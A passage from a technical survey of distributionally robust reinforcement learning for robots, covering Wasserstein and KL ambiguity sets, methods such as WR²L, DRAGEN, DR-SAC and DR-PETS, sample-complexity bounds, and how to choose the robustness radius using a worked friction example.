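If the return changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving probability from ξ to ξ′ lowers it by at most L d(ξ, ξ′). Averaging over the plan gives

worst average ≥ E_p0[J] − Lρ.

For costs, the worst average is at most the nominal average plus Lρ. L is called the Lipschitz constant.

In the friction example, L is 333 for A, 167 for C and 50 for B. The bound is exact for all three policies up to ρ = 0.18, so it gives the same two switching radii as the full calculation. In this range, robust training is the same as maximizing the average return minus a penalty for how steeply the return falls as friction changes. At ρ = 0.36, the bound for A is −30, although A never earns less than 0.

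The bound is loose because it extends the steepest fall anywhere, L, indefinitely. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces this straight line with a curve. For each nominal value, it computes the largest increase in loss within distance t, as a function of t. The smallest concave function above all these curves, evaluated at ρ, is an upper bound on the increase in average loss. For A, this function rises to 100 at a distance of 0.3 and then stays flat, so A's worst average at ρ = 0.36 is at least −10. A companion bound from the same curves shows that it is at most 12, and the true value is 0.

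Some losses have no finite worst case over a Wasserstein ball. If a loss grows with the square of a parameter's error, the adversary can move a small probability ε a distance of ρ/ε. The average distance is still ρ, but the average loss rises by roughly ρ²/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Chu proves that the worst-case loss is either finite at every positive radius or infinite at all of them. A designer with a quadratic tracking loss can keep the worst case finite by defining the ball with squared distance or by restricting the parameters to a bounded range.

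For robots, the main obstacle is that L is unknown. It can be estimated from the differences in return between sampled parameters, but if a robot falls over below some friction value, its return drops sharply there, and the samples may miss the drop. A bound based on such an estimate is therefore not guaranteed to hold. Chu tested the tighter bound on regression and classification, where the loss has a known formula, but not on control.

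### When the search for harder parameters is easy

Sinha and colleagues show that the search from each ξ is easy if the penalty for moving away from ξ grows faster than distance, as squared distance does, and its coefficient λ is large enough. Suppose the penalty is λ times half the squared distance, so that its slope increases by λ per unit of distance. Let M be the fastest rate at which the slope of the return can change. If λ exceeds M, the upward curve of the penalty outweighs any downward curve of the return, so their sum is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum that gradient descent starting at ξ finds.

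A smoothed version of policy A shows how restrictive this is. Let its return at friction f be

100 / (1 + exp(−(f − 0.35)/0.05)),

so it earns about 95 at friction 0.5 and 5 at 0.2. Here M is about 3,850. At λ = 4,000, the search moves friction 0.5 only to 0.43, where the policy still earns about 83.

At λ = 500, the adversary can lower its objective by moving to slick floors, but gradient descent may not find them. Starting from friction 0.8, the best destination is about 0.27, where a return of 16 plus a penalty of 71 gives 87, compared with 100 for staying put. The return is almost flat near 0.8, so gradient descent stops at a local minimum after moving by 0.0005 and never reaches the friction values where the return drops sharply.

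With a high enough fixed λ, training is simple. The program draws a parameter value, uses gradient descent to move it to a harder value nearby, and improves the policy there. Sinha and colleagues prove that, if the loss is smooth, this converges to a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training, though in their implementation it took 5 to 10 times as long. The average penalty, before multiplying by λ, gives the radius of the ball that the policy was trained against. If every search succeeded, the average loss at the moved values is the exact worst case for that radius. If a search stops too early, the policy looks more robust than it is.

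The guarantee doesn't extend to large disturbances. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst input change is NP-hard for ReLU networks, whose output has kinks, and they call their method a heuristic when λ is small. In image-classification tests, the method matched or beat other adversarial training methods against changes too small to see, but did worse than them against large ones.

Fixing λ also gives up control of the radius. In the three-value friction example with plain distance, any λ above 333 leaves A's distribution unchanged. Just below 333, all the probability at friction 0.5 moves to the slick floor, which corresponds to a radius of 0.18. No value of λ singles out a radius of 0.1 for A. At λ = 200, the radius is 0.18 for A and zero for B and C. The penalized objective still selects C whenever λ is between about 103 and 306, but it compares the policies under very different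 distributions.

### Searching a list of parameter values

With one or two parameters, a designer can avoid gradient search by evaluating the policy on a list of allowed values and computing the dual from a table:

```
choose an initial policy π, a radius ρ and allowed values z_1, ..., z_m
repeat
    draw ξ_1, ..., ξ_n from p0 and add them to the list for this round
    for each value z_k on the list
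        J_k = average return of several episodes with π at z_k
    find the λ ≥ 0 that maximizes
        (1/n) Σ_i min_k [ J_k + λ d(ξ_i, z_k) ] - λρ
    move each ξ_i to its best z_k, splitting ties to respect ρ
    w_k = share of the draws that end up at z_k
    change π a little to increase Σ_k w_k J_k, with the w_k held fixed
until the worst average stops improving
```

This finds the true worst distribution over the listed values, including values beyond a flat stretch. Most of the time goes into running the episodes, since the table is quick to compute.

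Noise in the estimated returns also causes more error here than in a KL ball. If 100 neighbouring values are equally hard and each estimated return has a standard deviation of 5, the lowest estimate will be about 12.5 points too low on average. Every draw close enough may then move to the value with that estimate, even though it is no harder than its neighbours. Running fresh episodes at the chosen values before updating the policy removes the bias from the reported return, but noise still affects which values are chosen.

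### WR²L: one worst parameter vector

*Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019) introduced WR²L, which scales to many parameters by searching for a single worst parameter vector ξ near a reference vector ξ₀ instead of a worst distribution. The Wasserstein distance compares next-state distributions, not distributions over parameters. The squared distance between the next-state distributions at ξ and ξ₀, averaged over many states and actions, must be at most ε. If the simulator is deterministic, this is the average squared difference between the two next states.

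The result is minimax training over a region of parameter space, which can differ greatly from training over a parameter-level ball. If the nominal friction is exactly 0.5, a parameter-level ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary put a third of the probability on friction 0.2, so A's average falls to 67. An adversary that must choose one friction value within 0.1 of 0.5 can't reach 0.2.

Abdullah and colleagues first let the adversary change a neural network that predicted the motion. The adversary found transitions that were bad for the policy but physically impossible, such as a pole whose angle changed while its angular velocity stayed the same. They therefore restricted the adversary to changing the simulator's physical parameters, which keeps the dynamics consistent.

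The average distance is hard to compute for every candidate ξ, so WR²L approximates it near ξ₀. The distance is zero at ξ₀ and cannot be negative, so its slope there is also zero, and the first term that matters is quadratic:

average squared distance ≈ ½ (ξ − ξ₀)ᵀ H (ξ − ξ₀).

The Hessian matrix H describes how quickly the distance grows in each direction. The program estimates H once, before training. It collects states by taking random actions in the reference simulator, perturbs the parameters with Gaussian noise, and measures how much the next states change.

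If g is the gradient of the return with respect to the parameters, the worst vector under a linear approximation of the return is

ξ = ξ₀ − √(2ε / (gᵀH⁻¹g)) H⁻¹g.

For example, suppose the return rises by 100 per unit of friction and falls by 10 per kilogram of mass, so g = (100, −10). Let H have 2 and 0.02 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let ε = 0.01. The formula then gives a vector with friction 0.07 lower and mass 0.71 kg higher. Each change uses half of the allowance and lowers the return by about 7. The program moves part of the way toward this vector, recomputes g and repeats. It then trains the policy at the resulting vector with a standard policy gradient method.

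Since the simulator supplies no gradients, WR²L uses a zero-order estimate of the return's gradient with respect to the simulator parameters, which needs only returns. It adds noise u with variance σ² to each parameter, runs the policy, and averages u × return / σ² over the runs. Perturbations with higher returns get more weight, so the average points toward parameters that raise the return. The derivation drops higher-order terms, so the estimate may be poor where the return changes abruptly with the parameters.

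Measuring distance by the effect on motion removes the need to compare kilograms with seconds, although the distance between states still depends on the units of position and velocity. The random actions are a more serious weakness, because a robot that moves at random may never run, and H may therefore miss a parameter that matters only at high speed. The method would then treat large changes in that parameter as small. H also describes only one step, but small differences can accumulate over an episode of 1,000 steps.

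Abdullah and colleagues tested WR²L on simulated control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They report that it achieved higher average returns on unfamiliar systems than two standard algorithms and two robust ones when a single parameter, such as pole length or torso density, varied. The two robust algorithms trained against disruptive forces or altered actions. When friction and torso density both varied, a larger ε made the policy work over a wider range.

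They then evaluated policies on 1,000 systems in which all the physical parameters varied (11 for a one-legged hopper and 21 for a half-cheetah). A policy trained only at the reference parameters mostly earned around 1,000 on the hopper, and its returns on the half-cheetah were spread almost evenly. WR²L policies mostly earned around 3,000 on the hopper and 4,500 on the half-cheetah, even when the adversary had changed only friction and torso density in training. Letting the adversary change every parameter raised the returns further.

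None of the competing methods trained on randomized physical parameters. The results therefore show that varying the parameters helped, but not that searching for the worst parameter vector worked better than drawing one at random. Abdullah and colleagues argue that gradient search should need fewer samples in high dimensions. They did not compare WR²L with EPOpt because they could not find its code. They left tests on real robots to future work.

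### DRAGEN: harder environments from a learned space

Some variations are hard to describe with a list of physical parameters. The shape of a mug, for instance, could take thousands of numbers to describe, and most random changes to those numbers would not produce a mug. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) presents a method for this problem called DRAGEN. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each environment into a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the environment from it. DRAGEN places the Wasserstein ball around the encoded training environments in the space of these vectors, called the latent space.

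A third network predicts the current policy's cost from the latent vector. Training limits this network's Lipschitz constant, so environments with very different predicted costs must be far apart in the latent space. Training also keeps the latent vectors small, because otherwise the networks could meet the limit by stretching the space.

After initial training, DRAGEN repeats the following steps, 30 times in the simulated experiments:

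1. Measure the policy's cost in every environment in the dataset.
2. Retrain the autoencoder and the cost predictor.
3. Select some environments and move their latent vectors uphill on predicted cost minus λ times the distance moved.
4. Decode the new vectors and add the resulting environments to the dataset.
5. Continue training the policy on the enlarged dataset.

The policy therefore trains on a mixture of original and harder environments, and the nominal distribution itself changes from round to round.

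The search in step 3 fixes λ rather than a radius, but it doesn't solve the penalized problem. Ren and Majumdar found it difficult to choose a fixed number of uphill steps, so they stop when the predicted cost has risen by a chosen share of its range. How far an environment moves therefore depends mainly on this target and the predictor's steepness. The distance in the penalty is not squared, so the bowl-shaped case above doesn't apply. If λ were above the predictor's Lipschitz constant, which the experiments hold near 0.04, the best choice would be to leave the environment unchanged.

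The Lipschitz bound for DRAGEN limits the worst average predicted cost to the nominal average plus 0.04ρ. It does not bound the cost of running the policy, because the Lipschitz limit applies only to the predictor. A predictor that changes slowly can satisfy the bound and still miss a sudden failure. Ren and Majumdar expect the limit to make the range of predicted costs narrower than the range of true costs, so they scale the stopping target.

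The first test of DRAGEN was to balance a simulated pendulum using a camera pointed at a background image. Policies were trained on street scenes at nine in the morning and tested under other conditions. At six in the evening, DRAGEN scored 0.44 on a scale where 1 is roughly the performance with full knowledge of the pendulum's state. Training without added images scored 0.26, and the best augmentation method, which added structured noise, scored 0.29. In heavy rain, DRAGEN scored 0.546, slightly below the 0.552 for plain pixel noise.

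Comparing the full method with a version that perturbed latent vectors at random, without predicting cost, helps separate the effect of searching for harder environments from that of the autoencoder. With handwritten digits as backgrounds, the full method earned 0.84 on the digit 6 and the random version 0.76. On the digit 3, they were practically equal (0.787 and 0.785). The search therefore helped in some cases but not all.

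The most relevant evidence for transfer comes from grasping with a real robot arm. Ren and Majumdar trained ten policies per method in simulation and tested three of them on hardware. The table shows the percentage of objects each of the three picked up.

| Training | 40 common objects | 10 toy blocks |
|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 97.5, 97.5, 95 | 100, 90, 90 |
| Domain randomization | 90, 90, 90 | 80, 80, 80 |
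| No added objects | 85, 85, 82.5 | 80, 70, 70 |

The ranking is the same for both sets of objects, but on the common objects DRAGEN's lead over domain randomization is only two or three objects out of 40. All the policies were tested on the same objects, so a different selection might have changed the gap. Domain randomization here also meant joining random shapes, which produced unrealistic objects. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the gain due to harder objects from the gain due to more realistic ones.

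The grasping experiment also shows that gradient search works poorly when the cost is flat. At first, the cost depended only on whether a grasp succeeded, and the search did not produce useful variety. Ren and Majumdar then scored each object by the lowest friction coefficient at which the grasp worked, tested in steps of 0.05 from 0.10 to 0.55, so the predictor could learn from degrees of difficulty. During policy training, however, friction stayed fixed at 0.3, so DRAGEN prepared the robot for new shapes but not for uncertain friction.

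### Generative models as ambiguity sets

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) defines its ambiguity set without a Wasserstein radius. The set contains the distributions that a generative model, such as a diffusion model, can produce with different network weights, as long as the model still reconstructs the nominal data with an error of at most ε. A diffusion model creates data by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps.

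To find the worst distribution, the program treats the model's denoising steps as actions and the resulting loss as a reward, then applies a policy gradient method of the kind used to train robots. A dual variable sets the penalty for reconstruction error and rises whenever the error exceeds ε. The method needs the value of the loss but not its gradient with respect to the generated data, so it could work with a black-box simulator, although every generated parameter value would require new episodes.

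The reconstruction limit bounds the reverse KL divergence from the nominal distribution, up to terms that don't depend on the weights being changed. Like the reverse KL ball, this limit still allows some probability at values far from the nominal distribution, so the realism of the generated data must come largely from what the model has learned to produce.

Wen and Yang trained a forecasting model on electricity data from California and tested it on 14 datasets from other years and regions. Their method had an average squared error of 0.0163, compared with 0.0230 for DRAGEN, 0.0288 for a KL ball, 0.0342 for a standard Wasserstein method and 0.0450 for ordinary training. In a second experiment, they classified handwritten digits. Neither experiment involved control, and DRAGEN was designed for robot environments and adapted to forecasting for this test, so the ranking may not hold for robots.

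Wen and Yang also describe several related methods from 2025. Cheng and colleagues learn a map that transports data toward worse cases and prove that its training converges. Other groups use the Sinkhorn distance, which adds to the transport cost a term that favors spreading probability out. This replaces the hard minimum over nearby values with a smooth average and produces continuous worst-case distributions. Wen and Yang mention no control tests for either approach. Hill's study is closer to control, since it trains adversarial models of the environment to defeat agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

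A generative model is less necessary for friction, mass and delay than for images or object shapes. The simulator already turns any allowed parameter vector into a working environment, so the designer can search those parameters directly.

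## Using a ball around each transition instead

Most proofs in this field concern transition-level balls, which surround the next-state distribution at each state and action rather than the distribution of friction or mass. These balls form a rectangular set of dynamics, so dynamic programming finds the exact worst-case return. Research on how much data robust learning needs has also dealt mainly with rectangular sets, as *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A designer who wants guarantees may therefore switch to transition-level balls even when the real uncertainty is in friction.

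### The robust Bellman equation

Let Q(s, a) be the best worst-case return a robot can secure after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over P in the ball at (s, a) of Σ P(s′) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over next states s′. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. Robust value iteration starts from any table of Q-values and keeps replacing every entry with the right-hand side. If two tables differ by at most d, their worst expected values over the same ball also differ by at most d, so each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.

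Suppose a robot must choose between driving fast and driving at a moderate speed. Driving fast leads to a state worth 0 if the wheels slip and 100 if they don't. Driving at a moderate speed leads to a state worth 40 if they slip and 90 if they don't. The nominal slip probability is 0.1 at either speed, there is no immediate reward, and γ = 0.95. The ordinary update gives 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 for fast and 0.95 × 85 = 80.8 for moderate. A KL ball of radius 0.1 lets the slip probability rise to 0.257, so the robust update gives 0.95 × 74.3 = 70.6 for fast and 0.95 × 77.2 = 73.3 for moderate. The preferred action changes from fast to moderate, and the state's value becomes 73.3.

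Apart from the discount, these figures match those for policies A and C under a parameter-level ball of the same radius. But with a ball around each transition, the adversary can raise the slip probability again on every stretch.

### Sharing one radius between actions

In this update, the adversary may use the full radius against both speeds. An s-rectangular set can be less pessimistic, because it can give the adversary one budget per state to divide among the actions. The best policy may then have to choose at random, which makes the update harder to compute. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, reduce it to a series of simpler problems:

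1. Guess a value θ for the state.
2. For each action, find the smallest deviation from the nominal distribution that lowers the action's expected value to θ.
3. Add up these deviations.
4. If the total exceeds the budget, the adversary can't hold the state's value down to θ, so raise the guess. Otherwise lower it.

With a shared KL budget of 0.1 in the example, the search ends at θ ≈ 79.6 before discounting, compared with 77.2 when each action has its own ball of radius 0.1. To reach 79.6, the adversary must raise the slip probability to about 0.20 for fast driving and 0.21 for moderate driving, which uses up the budget. The robot secures this value by driving fast on about a third of its visits to the state. If it always drove at moderate speed, the adversary would use the whole budget on that action and lower the value to 77.2.

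One round of ordinary value iteration takes time proportional to AS² for S states and A actions. For KL balls, the method of Ho and colleagues adds only a logarithmic factor. On random problems with 10 to 100 states, their KL update ran roughly 30 to 300 times as fast as the commercial solver MOSEK. This speed makes robust planning practical for problems that fit in a table, such as inventory control. But the table grows quickly with the number of state variables. A robot with six continuous variables, each divided into ten intervals, has a million states.

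### How much data the guarantees require

Sample-complexity results usually assume that the learner can request a random next state from the nominal model for any state and action. It then estimates the nominal probabilities from N requests per pair and runs robust value iteration on the estimates. For rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

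samples in total to get within ε of the best return, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is ten billion.

Robustness can make learning easier. For total variation balls of radius ρ, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report a requirement of

SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, ρ) ε²),

with a matching lower bound. At ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is a tenth of the ordinary number. The reason is that the adversary can send the system to the worst state with probability ρ from anywhere. No state can therefore be worth more than about 1/ρ above the worst one, and smaller differences in value reduce the effect of estimation errors.

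KL balls require more samples. The number depends on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, because a KL adversary can greatly inflate the probabilities of rare events, which are hard to estimate from the sample. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves the tightest bounds so far. With γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.1 and a radius of 0.1, the number of samples needed under these bounds is between about 11 and 35 times that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The best earlier upper bound was 1,000 times the ordinary requirement.

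Once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), the number of samples needed falls to about SA/p_min and no longer depends on ε. The adversary can then choose any possible next state with certainty, so the learner only has to find out which next states are possible. For p_min = 0.1, this happens at a radius of 2.3, where the KL ball in the friction example also became minimax. For chi-square balls, Chi and colleagues note that robust learning can be much harder than ordinary learning at some radii.

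### Q-learning and policy gradients for Wasserstein balls

*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein ball around each transition. The dual is the same kind as for a parameter-level ball, but with next states in place of parameters. The search is therefore for worse next states near those the nominal model produces, rather than for harder parameters.

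Neufeld and Sester (2024) applied Q-learning to Wasserstein balls. Q-learning improves a table of Q-values from one sampled transition at a time. Hafsi and colleagues describe Neufeld and Sester's method as limited to tabular updates and deterministic policies. They developed a policy gradient method that handles randomized policies and can use neural networks.

The policy gradient is harder to compute here because changing the policy changes which transitions are worst. Hafsi and colleagues prove that the program can ignore this dependence if the worst next-state distribution is unique everywhere and some stability conditions hold. It can then compute the usual policy gradient along trajectories generated by the current worst transitions, weighting each action by its robust Q-value.

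When two next-state distributions tie for the worst return, the worst-case return may have no ordinary gradient to follow. Suppose a small policy change raises the return by 2 per unit under one distribution and lowers it by 1 under the other. The worst-case return then falls by 1, and reversing the change makes it fall by 2, so neither direction helps. For finite problems, Hafsi and colleagues handle ties with linear programs and prove that their exact scheme never lowers the worst-case return. It settles at policies that no small change improves, but these may not be the best overall. In tests on finite problems, a practical version came close to the policies computed by exact dynamic programming. They also tested it on one simulated continuous-control example.

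### Deep learning from recorded data: DR-SAC

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep learning algorithm for continuous actions. SAC uses one network, the critic, to estimate returns and another to choose actions, and its objective includes a bonus for random behaviour. DR-SAC places a KL ball around each transition and learns from a fixed dataset, without a simulator.

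The KL dual requires the average of exp(−V(s′)/β) over many possible next states, but when states are continuous, the dataset usually contains only one next state for each state and action. With a single sample, −β log exp(−V(s′)/β) equals V(s′), so the pessimism disappears. Cui and colleagues therefore use the recorded transitions to train a variational autoencoder, a network that generates random samples resembling its training data. It generates several plausible next states for each recorded state and action, and the program averages over them.

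The dual also needs its own best β for every state and action. DR-SAC trains a network that outputs β for any pair, which replaces thousands of separate searches. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, this took less than 2 percent of the training time of the exact searches and gave similar or better robustness. Their convergence proof assumes a finite number of actions, so it doesn't cover the continuous version they tested.

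They trained on five simulated tasks and then changed the physics or added noise:

| Task | Change after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | Outperformed SAC by 35% |
| Lunar lander | Engine power changed by 20% | Average reward of 240; every other method below 180 |
| Lunar lander | Engine power reduced by 30% | 9.8 times SAC's reward |
| Half-cheetah | Back damping varied within 50% | Stayed above 6,300; SAC fell below 5,950 |

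The factor of 9.8 is large partly because SAC's reward had fallen close to zero. On the half-cheetah, the gap was about 6 percent. Training took 36 minutes on the lunar lander, compared with 16 for SAC and 238 for RFQI, an earlier robust method based on total variation. RFQI performed poorly on the pendulum and half-cheetah even without changes, so it was a weak baseline there. None of the methods trained on varied lengths, engine powers or damping, so it is unclear whether domain randomization would have done as well.

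### DR-PETS and its ball over learned models

*DR-PETS* (Jesawada, Acernese and colleagues, 2025) introduces its method in terms of rectangular sets, but its ball is around a distribution over learned models rather than around individual transitions. The method builds on PETS, which trains several neural networks to predict a system's motion from recorded data. Before each action, PETS simulates many action sequences with these networks and selects the best. DR-PETS centers a Wasserstein ball on the distribution that gives each network equal weight. Each draw from a distribution in the ball is a complete model of the dynamics and stays fixed for the whole plan. The ball therefore resembles a parameter-level one, with learned models in place of simulator parameters.

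For a small radius ρ, Jesawada and colleagues approximate the worst average return by

average return − ρ × √(average squared steepness),

where steepness measures how fast the return changes when a network's predictions change. The planner thus avoids action sequences that work only if the predictions are accurate. This is a first-order approximation, so it doesn't guarantee the return at any particular radius.

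The tests used five networks and 50 simulations per setting. When the pendulum weighed 1 kg in training and 0.5 to 1.5 kg in testing, the difference between DR-PETS and PETS was marginal. When the cart-pole had a 0.5-metre pole in training, both methods deteriorated sharply at pole lengths beyond 0.6 metres, though DR-PETS did so more gradually.

### Robustness as regularization

The steepness penalty is an example of regularization, which means adding a term to the objective that discourages fragile solutions. In some supervised learning problems, a Wasserstein-robust objective is exactly equivalent to a regularized one. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a weaker result for sequential decisions. They estimate a separate transition model from each recorded episode and place a Wasserstein ball of radius α, at every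 state, around the distribution that weights these models equally. For any policy,

worst-case return ≥ average return over the estimated models − κα.

The number κ depends on the policy but never exceeds bγR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward and b is a constant in the proof. Derman and Mannor suggest subtracting α times this limit from the average return, which requires only ordinary value iteration. The result is a valid lower bound, but it isn't useful for training because subtracting the same amount from every policy's return leaves their ranking unchanged. The bound may also be very loose. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and b = 1, the penalty is 9,900 per unit of radius, although no return can exceed 100.

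Ho and colleagues discuss a later equivalence by Derman and others that makes robust planning almost as fast as ordinary planning for s-rectangular sets. However, the equivalence allows the adversary to choose "probabilities" that are negative or don't add up to one, and the set must shrink as the number of states grows.

### What the substitution costs

A transition-level ball covers a friction value if it contains the next-state distribution at that friction for every state and action the robot can reach. If the ball covers every value that p0 includes, its worst-case return is a lower bound on the return at each value, and therefore also on the average return under any distribution in a KL ball around p0. This worst case is no higher than the lowest of those returns, so a transition-level ball that covers all these values is at least as pessimistic as minimax training, which the parameter-level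 ball was meant to avoid.

A smaller radius doesn't restore the parameter-level objective. The earlier robot must cross ten stretches of floor without slipping, and the probability of low friction is 0.1. A parameter-level KL ball of radius 0.1 lowers its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.743. A transition-level ball of the same radius allows a slip probability of 0.257 on every stretch, so the chance of success falls to 0.743¹⁰, or about 0.05. Yet this ball excludes the uniformly slick floor, which would require a radius of 2.3. Dividing the radius by ten raises the worst-case chance only to 0.21, and even a radius of zero gives only 0.35, the earlier figure for independent stretches.

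The difference grows with episode length. KL divergence adds up over steps, so a radius of 0.1 per transition lets the distribution of whole episodes diverge by up to 100 over 1,000 steps. A parameter-level ball of radius 0.1 limits that divergence to 0.1 at any length. If the adversary lowers the expected value of the next state by c at every step, the return falls by γc/(1 − γ), or 99c at γ = 0.99.

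A KL ball around each transition is useless for a deterministic simulator with fixed parameters. The nominal model gives probability one to a single next state, and changing the friction changes that state, so the divergence between the two models is infinite. This raises a doubt about the DR-SAC results on the pendulum, whose motion is deterministic. The autoencoder produces a spread of next states that can be reweighted within the ball, but that spread has to come from the network, not from uncertainty about the pendulum's length.

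A Wasserstein ball can cover such a change, but it also covers many others. A skidding robot slows by friction × 9.8 m/s², so lowering friction from 0.5 to 0.2 changes its speed by about 0.03 m/s in a step of 0.01 seconds. If the distance between states adds the difference in position, in metres, to the difference in speed, in metres per second, a ball of radius 0.03 contains the transition on the slick floor. The same ball also lets the adversary leave the speed alone and shift the robot by 3 centimetres at every step, which adds up to 3 metres in a second. Rescaling position and speed reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

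Changing mass or friction is still a fair way to test a policy trained this way. A heavier payload alters the transitions at many states at once. If all the altered transitions lie inside their balls, the worst-case return is a guaranteed lower bound on the policy's return with that payload. If some lie outside, the test measures robustness that the guarantee doesn't cover. In either case, a good result doesn't show that the ball had the right shape, because the policy may have become more cautious everywhere. To find out, the designer needs to compare it with a policy trained on varied masses.

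A ball around each transition makes sense for a designer who has recorded data but no simulator, or whose main modeling errors come from effects that change from step to step, such as gusts or irregular contacts. It also suits problems small enough to represent in a table, where exact algorithms and sample bounds apply. A ball around the simulator parameters is better when the designer has a working simulator and a few parameters that stay fixed during an episode, even though training against it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

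## Setting the radius before training

In the friction example, the radius alone determines whether robust training selects A, C or B, so guessing the radius amounts to guessing the policy. A designer can instead base the radius on the number of real systems measured, the accuracy of those measurements, trials on real systems kept out of training, or a comparison of policies trained at several radii. Measurements can support a mathematical guarantee, but only under conditions that many robot projects don't meet.

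### A ball that contains the true distribution

Suppose a designer measures friction on 50 floors chosen at random from those where the robots will work. Five have a friction of 0.2, 30 have 0.5 and 15 have 0.8, which gives the nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The true shares probably differ somewhat, because another 50 floors would have given other counts. Ben-Tal and colleagues make the ball just large enough to contain the true shares with a chosen probability. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives their rule for k parameter values and n observations. For a KL ball and 95 percent confidence, it is

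ρ = χ²(k − 1) / (2n),

where χ²(k − 1) is the 95 percent quantile of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

The rule follows from the size of sampling errors. When two distributions are close, their KL divergence is about half their chi-square divergence, so it grows with the square of the errors in the shares. Those errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For large n, 2n times the divergence behaves like a sum of k − 1 squared standard normal variables, which has a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The count is k − 1 because the last share follows from the others. The same radius works for both directions of KL, and a chi-square ball needs twice the radius. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) states the rule for any φ-divergence whose function φ is smooth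 where the two distributions agree. The formula doesn't apply to total variation, which has a kink there.

With three friction values, the quantile is 5.99. Fifty floors give a radius of 0.060, which selects C, and 500 floors with the same shares give a radius of 0.006, which selects A. The selection changes from C to A between 67 and 68 floors.

If the ball contains the true distribution, every policy's worst average is a lower bound on its true average. This holds even if training stopped at a mediocre policy, as long as the program computes the worst average correctly. At n = 50, C's worst average is 79.1. The 95 percent means that if many designers each surveyed 50 random floors and followed the rule, about 95 percent of their balls would contain the true distribution.

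That figure is a large-sample approximation, and it can fail when some conditions are rare. If 2 percent of all floors are icy, a survey of 50 floors has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no icy ones. The nominal distribution then gives ice zero probability, so no KL ball around it contains the true distribution, whatever the radius.

The rule also depends on how finely the designer divides the parameter range. Splitting the three kinds of floor into ten narrower categories raises the radius at n = 50 from 0.060 to 0.169. With 30 categories the radius reaches 0.43 and the designer would select B, although the floors, the data and the returns of the three policies are unchanged. The powertrain's six parameters, with ten values each, have a million combinations, so a radius of 0.1 would require measuring about five million cars.

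### A ball that bounds only the return

A much smaller radius is enough if the designer only wants a bound on the average return, because the ball then has to allow for the error in one number, however many probabilities are uncertain.

For a fixed policy, let σ be the standard deviation of its return across floors. The average over n sampled floors has a standard error of σ/√n, so a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound lies 1.645 σ/√n below it. The worst average over a small KL ball lies about σ√(2ρ) below the nominal average. Setting the two equal gives

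ρ = 1.645² / (2n) = 2.71 / (2n).

σ has cancelled, so the same radius works for every policy, and so has k. The number 2.71 is the 90 percent quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove that this radius gives exactly the intended confidence as n grows, for the best average that any decision can achieve. They assume that the best decision is unique and that the divergence is smooth, as KL and chi-square are.

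In the friction example, the two rules select different policies at n = 50:

| What the ball must cover | Floors measured | KL radius | Policy selected | Its worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three shares | 50 | 0.060 | C | 79.1 |
| The average return | 50 | 0.027 | A | 82.4 |
| All three shares | 500 | 0.0060 | A | 86.6 |
| The average return | 500 | 0.0027 | A | 87.7 |

The smaller ball gives the better guarantee. Sampling error alone therefore doesn't justify choosing C, even with 50 floors. A designer who prefers C needs another reason, such as an expected change in the mix of floors or the harm done when A slides away. The margin is thin, though, because C becomes the better choice when the share of slick floors reaches 0.2, and the highest plausible share is 0.176 by the approximate rule and 0.199 by an exact binomial calculation.

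Lam measured how far the larger radius overshoots a coverage target of 95 percent. In his test, a shop orders 30 units of a product, and demand takes one of k values. He repeatedly drew 30 observations, computed the highest and lowest average loss over the ball, and checked whether the true average lay between them. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, the interval contained the true average 99.6 percent of the time for k = 5 and always for k = 10 and above. With one degree of freedom, it did so between 94.1 and 95.4 percent of the time, as good as the textbook normal interval. However, the smaller ball that one degree of freedom gives contains the true distribution less than 95 percent of the time, and never if that distribution is continuous.

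This is possible because a true distribution outside the ball usually does no harm, since it may differ from the nominal one in ways that leave the return unchanged or raise it. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) describes the same effect for a linear constraint with ten independent uncertain parameters. The set of allowed values needs a radius of 4.28 standard deviations to contain all ten parameters with 95 percent probability, but a radius of 1.645 is enough to satisfy the constraint with that probability.

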